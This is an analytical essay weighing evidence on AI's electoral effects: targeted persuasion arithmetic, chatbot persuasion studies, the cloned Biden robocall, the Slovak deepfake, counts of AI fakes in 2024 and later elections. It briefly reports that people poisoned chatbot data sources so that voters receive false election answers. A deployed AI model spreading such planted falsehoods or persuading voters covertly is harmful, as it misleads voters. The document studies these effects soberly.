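West's argument was about close states, and Wisconsin had the narrowest result of 2024 in percentage terms. In the official count, Trump beat Harris by about 29,400 votes out of about 3.42 million. Let N be the number of voters, u the share who are undecided, r the share of those whom the losing campaign reaches, and M the winning margin. Since each switch narrows the gap by two, the fraction of reached voters who must switch to produce a tie is:

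M / (2 × N × u × r)

If u is 0.06, as in the Emerson poll, and r is 0.5, the campaign reaches about 102,600 undecided voters and needs about 14,700 of them, or about one in seven, to switch. Only people who would otherwise have voted for Trump can switch to Harris. If the undecided voters would have split evenly, Harris would have needed more than a quarter of the would-be Trump voters her campaign reached.

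None of the measured effects is that large. An advertisement that changed the vote of 0.7 percent of the people it reached would switch about 700 votes. A chatbot that changed one vote in 25 would switch about 4,100, and one that matched the one in ten measured in Canada and Poland would switch about 10,300. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Voters the campaign aims at | Share it reaches | Share of those reached who must switch |
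|---|---|---|
| Undecided, 6 percent of voters | 50 percent | 14.3 percent |
| Undecided, 10 percent of voters | 100 percent | 4.3 percent |
| All voters | 50 percent | 0.86 percent |
| Undecided, 6 percent of voters | 0.9 percent, as with the paid chatbot invitation | More than 100 percent |

In the last case the campaign would have only about 1,800 conversations, so it would lose even if every one changed a vote. The third row is the most favourable to West's broader point, since 0.86 percent is not far above the estimates for advertising, but it involves no precise targeting. Aiming only at undecided voters saves money but reduces the number of votes a campaign can change, so each message has to work much better. Winning Wisconsin alone would not have changed the national outcome, because Trump won all seven of the most contested states.

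### AI targeting in the 2024 campaign

Little public information exists about how campaigns used AI to choose which voters to target in 2024. Committee on House Administration Democrats' *How AI is already changing the 2024 election* (2023), an April news item on a congressional website, reported that operatives in both parties were using AI to identify donors and voters more efficiently. The Higher Ground Labs survey found little such use on the Democratic side, and there does not seem to be a comparable survey of Republican campaigns.

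The shortage of reports is weak evidence that campaigns did not use AI to target voters, because campaigns have good reasons to keep their voter models and internal tests secret. Kim and colleagues also explain that only the targeted people see a targeted advertisement, and that the data platforms release to researchers are often too general to show who saw what. Secrecy is a weaker defence of West's claim about tailored messages, because researchers can test those without a campaign's help, and most of their tests have found little or no advantage from tailoring.

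### Chatbots and voters in 2026

In his May 2023 commentary, West described campaigns sending messages to voters but did not anticipate that voters would ask chatbots political questions. He knew this was possible by January 2024, when he told Katie Couric Media about a chatbot from the Republican presidential candidate Asa Hutchinson. The chatbot used Hutchinson's speeches, statements and press releases to answer questions about his positions, and West thought it was a helpful way to inform voters.

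By 2026 this kind of exchange was much more common. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) says that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. It adds that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. The study compared AI with ordinary survey participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

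When a voter starts the conversation, nobody has to pay for an advertisement to attract them, which removes the obstacle that Chen and colleagues identified. But general-purpose chatbots don't usually have instructions to win votes for a candidate. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, telling a model to argue for one side made it much more persuasive than letting it discuss the subject naturally. Lin and Hackenburg's teams gave all their chatbots such instructions, so their results probably overstate the influence of everyday use.

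The companies that train ChatGPT and its competitors, not campaigns, control how these chatbots answer political questions. Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should cover this training as well as what the chatbots tell voters.

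## Deepfakes and disinformation in the 2024 elections

A deceptive deepfake makes a voter believe in an event that never happened, whereas a targeted advertisement tries to change what the voter thinks about real events. West predicted that anyone would be able to make convincing fakes and that voters would be unable to recognise them. The relevant numbers are how many fakes existed, how many people saw them, how many believed them, and how many votes changed as a result. Most of the evidence from 2024 is about the first two.

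### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is unusually well documented, because the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs it from emails, payment records and interviews. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans, cloned Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the magician said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make.

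The next evening, two days before the primary, a calling company dialled 9,581 numbers from Kramer's list of likely Democratic voters. The cloned voice told voters to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. Kramer had falsified the caller ID so the calls seemed to come from a former state Democratic Party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

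West was right that making such a fake would require no technical training, but distributing it was harder. Kramer needed a voter list, a company to place the calls and a plausible caller ID number, and he knew how to get them because he had worked on campaigns for decades. Nobody appears to have measured how many people answered, believed the voice or stayed at home. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary on write-in votes.

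The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID, which applies whether or not a call uses AI. CyberScoop reports that the agency charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls and then doubled the total because the conduct was egregious. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer testified he had wanted to warn the public about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count.

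Kramer said he would not pay the fine, but Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. After Kramer failed to appear in a separate civil case, a federal court ruled against him and permanently barred him from making similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs.

### The Slovak recording

Some commentators believed that a deepfake had already decided an election. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia voted, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election.

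Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the recording spread. The sound was so poor that the video carried subtitles. The video had about 13,000 views on a former justice minister's Telegram channel and about 50,000 through a former member of parliament's Facebook posts. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP estimated more than 100,000 views in total, plus 30,000 from an Instagram post. The police issued a warning about an hour after the Facebook posts, and AFP published its correction the same night. But Slovak law bars the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, which made the fake harder to rebut.

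Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. For the recording to account for that lead, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's, which is more than half the recording's known views. The recording also reached an unknown number of people through chain emails and private messages, and a smaller shift could still have affected which parties were able to form a coalition.

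De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute that the recording swung the result. Exit polls showing Šimečka ahead were part of the case that it did, but De Nadal and Jančárik point out that Fico's supporters often distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer them. Exit polls are also poor evidence of the recording's effect because they question people who have already voted, so any votes it changed would show up in the polls too. De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on years of pro-Kremlin propaganda and on public distrust. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation.

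*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls. This is more plausible than the idea that it changed voters' minds, since it confirmed what many of the disenchanted already suspected. But the paper's summary calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical, because its author had little data.

### The Swift images and the Harris crowd

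In August 2024 Trump shared pictures on Truth Social that implied Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Many of the pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts were AI-generated, but two showed a real Trump supporter. One post carried a "satire" label. Another image showed Swift asking people to vote for Trump, and it is unclear whether its maker used AI or ordinary editing software. Kapoor and Narayanan, who examined the pictures in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that the campaign could have produced similar ones by handing out T-shirts at a rally. Swift endorsed Harris the following month and mentioned the false endorsement as a reason for speaking publicly.

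The same month, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at Harris's rally near Detroit on 7 August was AI-generated. Other images of the event confirmed that the crowd was real. Tuquero describes two other attempts to exploit the liar's dividend. Trump had also claimed that a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, although it used real clips. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported that he had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum.

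Politicians tried the excuse in these cases, but they benefit only if somebody believes it. Nobody seems to have measured how many people did in the case of the Harris photograph, and a rally with many witnesses is easy to verify. The excuse would be harder to disprove for a private recording with no witnesses.

Suspicion of AI also spread without politicians encouraging it. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a law firm's summary of research by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, mentions a rumour that Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake because his skin looked the wrong colour. In Britain, people accused a real parliamentary candidate of being AI-generated because the candidate's profile picture looked edited. The candidate received online abuse, according to Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*.

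### Counting the fakes

WIRED magazine collected 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide, and Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all of them. They found no intent to deceive in 39, which included parodies, wrong answers from chatbots, and campaign material such as openly translated speeches. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

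The estimate weakens the claim that AI made deception affordable, since Kramer's $150 recording was not much cheaper than an impersonator would have been. It does less to weaken West's point about access, because a person with a voice-cloning tool can work alone, without having to find an impersonator who is willing to help.

Other researchers collected falsehoods of every kind and counted how many involved AI. The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* covers 941 pieces of false content about the American presidential election. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-made items among these by seven to one. The News Literacy Project left out false claims by the candidates themselves, so AI's share of all the falsehoods voters heard was probably even smaller.

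Meta reported the lowest figure. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Because that total covers every subject, AI's share of political misinformation could be higher. Outsiders cannot check the figure, and it excludes other platforms. Clegg says that Russian-linked videos about the American election appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps.

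The Turing Institute counted only fakes that went viral. It confirmed 16 in Britain's general election, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections. Gilbert + Tobin report that the institute found "far higher" but still moderate volumes in the United States.

Researchers at Purdue University keep a database of political deepfakes, and Tuquero reports that satire was the most common purpose. But Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) explain in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that they collected mostly American cases that had already attracted public attention, and initially left out audio-only fakes, which would have excluded the Biden call.

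All these counts are minimums because they omit fakes that nobody recognised, which may include the most convincing ones. Journalists would very likely have noticed a fake that swayed a presidential election, but they might have missed one in a local race, where fewer people check.

American intelligence agencies, which had access to evidence that outside researchers lacked, reached a similar conclusion about foreign governments. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that AI had improved and sped up parts of Russian and Iranian influence operations but had not revolutionised them. The risk depended on whether foreign actors could evade the restrictions on commercial tools, build their own advanced models, or target and distribute the results well. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an official said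 they were behind in all three. The assessment came 45 days before the election and did not cover Americans who made fakes.

### Who saw the fakes and who believed them

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small effect to limited demand for misinformation, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had in 2023. People who already agree with a false story are less suspicious of it and may share it knowing it is false, so a crude edit serves them as well as a deepfake. People who disagree with the story are hard to convince however good the fake is.

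The Turing Institute's tracking of three prominent American deepfakes fits this account. Gilbert + Tobin report that the ten most influential accounts sharing a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views. Sharing peaked after Elon Musk, who owns X and supported Trump, reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. The ten accounts that did most to spread it included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all reporting that it was fake. Many people therefore saw the picture with the correction, so its view count overstates how many people it deceived.

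Stockwell found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. A small effect could have gone undetected, since nobody ran the comparison needed to find one. In one survey, 48 percent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who only became more certain of an existing choice could also answer yes.

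The evidence on whether people can recognise fakes is mixed. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news on average but too doubtful of true news. But judging a news story is a different task from recognising a cloned voice. In the October 2024 Brookings podcast, West described a call that Senator Ben Cardin received from someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister. The voice convinced Cardin, who became suspicious only when the caller asked leading questions about firing missiles into Russia. "Impossible" was therefore too strong, but people may have to rely on context when a fake looks or sounds real.

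The demand argument has limits, some of which its supporters accept. Kapoor and Narayanan think it applies best to close races in polarised countries where the main parties can reach voters equally well. De Nadal and Jančárik add that researchers cannot see what circulates in encrypted messages, that people in countries with little trust in the news probably consume more misinformation, and that a small group of believers can still have great political influence. Some politicians also shared the Slovak recording as if it were real, which may have increased its influence.

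Vote counts also do not measure all of the harm. Stockwell reports that some voters were unsure whether genuine election material was real. Deepfake pornography depicted female politicians in Britain, many of whom said it distressed them. Stockwell warns that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office, which would affect elections without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

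### West's reply after the election

West assessed the election in *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024), which Brookings published on 7 November, two days after the vote. He accepted that inflation, immigration and dissatisfaction with Biden helped Trump win, but argued that disinformation had shaped how voters saw the candidates and what the media covered. He also wrote that generative AI had made fakes easy to create and spread, though his examples do little to support this.

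| West's example | Where it came from | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants eating cats and dogs | A false claim about Haitians in Ohio that Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, repeated | People made AI images to illustrate the claim after it had spread |
| Hurricane relief money going to undocumented immigrants | False claims about the federal emergency agency | AI did not drive the spread, according to Bruce Schneier of Harvard |
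| Harris hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | A fake picture on social media | Unclear, since West does not say how its maker produced it |
| Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, abusing a young man | Russian influence operatives | Unclear, though intelligence agencies found signs of manipulation |
| A Haitian man voting in two Georgia counties | A fake video made in Russia | None reported; similar Russian videos used actors |

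ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) gives the assessment of the Walz story, and Tuquero reports Schneier's view and the Russian use of actors. The pet story is the best example of what AI added, which was many pictures for a claim that was already famous because a presidential candidate had made it.

West wrote that polling data "suggest" that false claims affected voters' views, but he named no poll. He pointed out that voters' opinions on immigration, crime and the economy were much worse than official statistics justified. This gap does not show what caused it. Prices can anger people even after inflation has slowed, and voters may have believed false claims about Harris because they already disliked her. Only a comparison with similar people who never heard the claims could separate these explanations. West had conceded in the October podcast that researchers lacked the data to measure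 disinformation's effect definitively.

West's claim about the campaign narrative is easier to defend. Candidates repeated the false story about immigrants eating pets, and journalists spent time reporting and refuting it. But a story can dominate the news without changing many votes, and this one would have existed without AI.

### Elections since 2024

The low numbers in 2024 might have reflected immature tools. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) looked for deepfakes in a later election by running an automated detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. Unlike a database of known cases, this method can find fakes that nobody has noticed yet.

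The detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images as AI-generated. In a test on images from the same platforms, it correctly identified 77.9 percent of fakes and 99.2 percent of real pictures. If it performed equally well on the whole collection, about 6.6 percent of the images were AI-generated, and about one in eight of the flagged images was real. The researchers call all of these images deepfakes, but about half were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and some were only edited logos.

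AI-generated images made up 7.9 percent of the pictures on X but received only 0.5 percent of the views, and harmful political ones received 0.1 percent. Realistic fabricated pictures were rarer but attracted more views than most other political fakes. The researchers therefore worry more about a few believable fabrications than about a large number of fakes. They did not study video, audio, Facebook or private messages, or whether viewers believed the images.

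Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, reviewed elections around the world that year and found new kinds of misuse, including financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. People also planted false material in the data that chatbots draw on, so that voters who asked about an election might get a false answer. This method avoids part of the distribution problem that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, because voters come looking for information and have no video to inspect for flaws.

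In the 2026 midterms, some of the most visible deepfakes came from official campaigns, such as the invented monologue in Paxton's advertisement against Talarico. The demand argument applies less well to these advertisements than to posts by anonymous partisans, because a campaign can pay to show a fake to voters who weren't looking for it. This doesn't establish whether the advertisements deceived anyone.
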